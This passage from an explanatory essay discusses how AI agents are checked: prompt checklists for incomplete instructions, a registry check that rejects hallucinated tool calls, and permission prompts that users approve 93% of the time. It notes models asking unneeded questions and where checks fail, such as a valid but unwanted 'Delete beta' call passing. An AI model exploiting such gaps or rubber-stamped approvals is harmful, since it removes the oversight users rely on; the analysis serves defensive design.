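Developers can also improve a model's questions without retraining it. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) use solved tasks to find out what people tend to leave out of their instructions. For example, someone who wants a program to remove duplicates from a list may not mention whether to preserve the order. On a set of coding tasks with incomplete instructions, adding the resulting checklist to a model's prompt raised the share it solved by about 33 percentage points. A checklist like this covers recurring gaps, but it may miss a rare one, such as the twice-yearly job, if nothing similar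 appears in the past tasks.

### Closing lists that the system owns

For some lists, an assistant should take an item's absence as proof that it doesn't exist. The software that runs an agent keeps a registry of the tools the agent can call. If `wipe_disk` isn't in the registry, the agent has no such tool, and asking the user whether one exists would be pointless.

Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, turns this into a simple software check that rejects a call if the tool is not registered, an input is undeclared or missing, or a value has the wrong type, such as "lots" for an amount of money. Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke mistakes, and the check rejected all 322 faulty calls they made. As Iyer acknowledges, this result is expected because the same registry determined which calls counted as faulty.

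In the experiment, the models called nonexistent tools 34 times when they wrote their calls as free text, but only 3 times when the interface restricted them to the listed tools. Iyer also argues that the software has to check that a tool is in the registry before it checks permissions, because permission rules depend on the tool's risk level and an invented tool has no entry listing one. If the software runs everything that it doesn't explicitly refuse, it will run the invented call.

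Even this closed list can be ambiguous, because many agents connect to several tool servers through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard, and two servers may offer different tools under the same name. The unique name assumption then fails, much as it would if "beta" were an alias for gamma. Iyer solves this by identifying each tool by its server as well as its name. The check also can't detect a valid call that the user doesn't want. For example, "Delete beta" passes because it uses a real tool and a real database.

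The registry determines which tools the agent can use, whereas a job can read beta without having an entry in the access log. An approval system can work like the registry if the company counts an approval only once someone has recorded it.

### When people approve everything

Many agents ask for permission before they act, and Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't measure how carefully users read the prompts, because approving most of them is right if most of the proposed actions are harmless. But users who keep approving prompts have less and less reason to read them closely, and may miss the rare one they should refuse.

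If the user approves without reading, q is no higher than p, and the prompt takes time without making the action safer. The prompt may even do harm if the developer counts it as a safeguard and leaves out backups. Unneeded questions make the problem worse, including those that models asked in ClosureBench when the record already contained the answer.

An assistant can ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo, and include what the user needs to decide. If it just asks "Allow this command?", the engineer has little reason to hesitate. She would know to check the job schedule if it asked, "Delete beta? It has had no reads for 90 days, but I can't open the job schedule."
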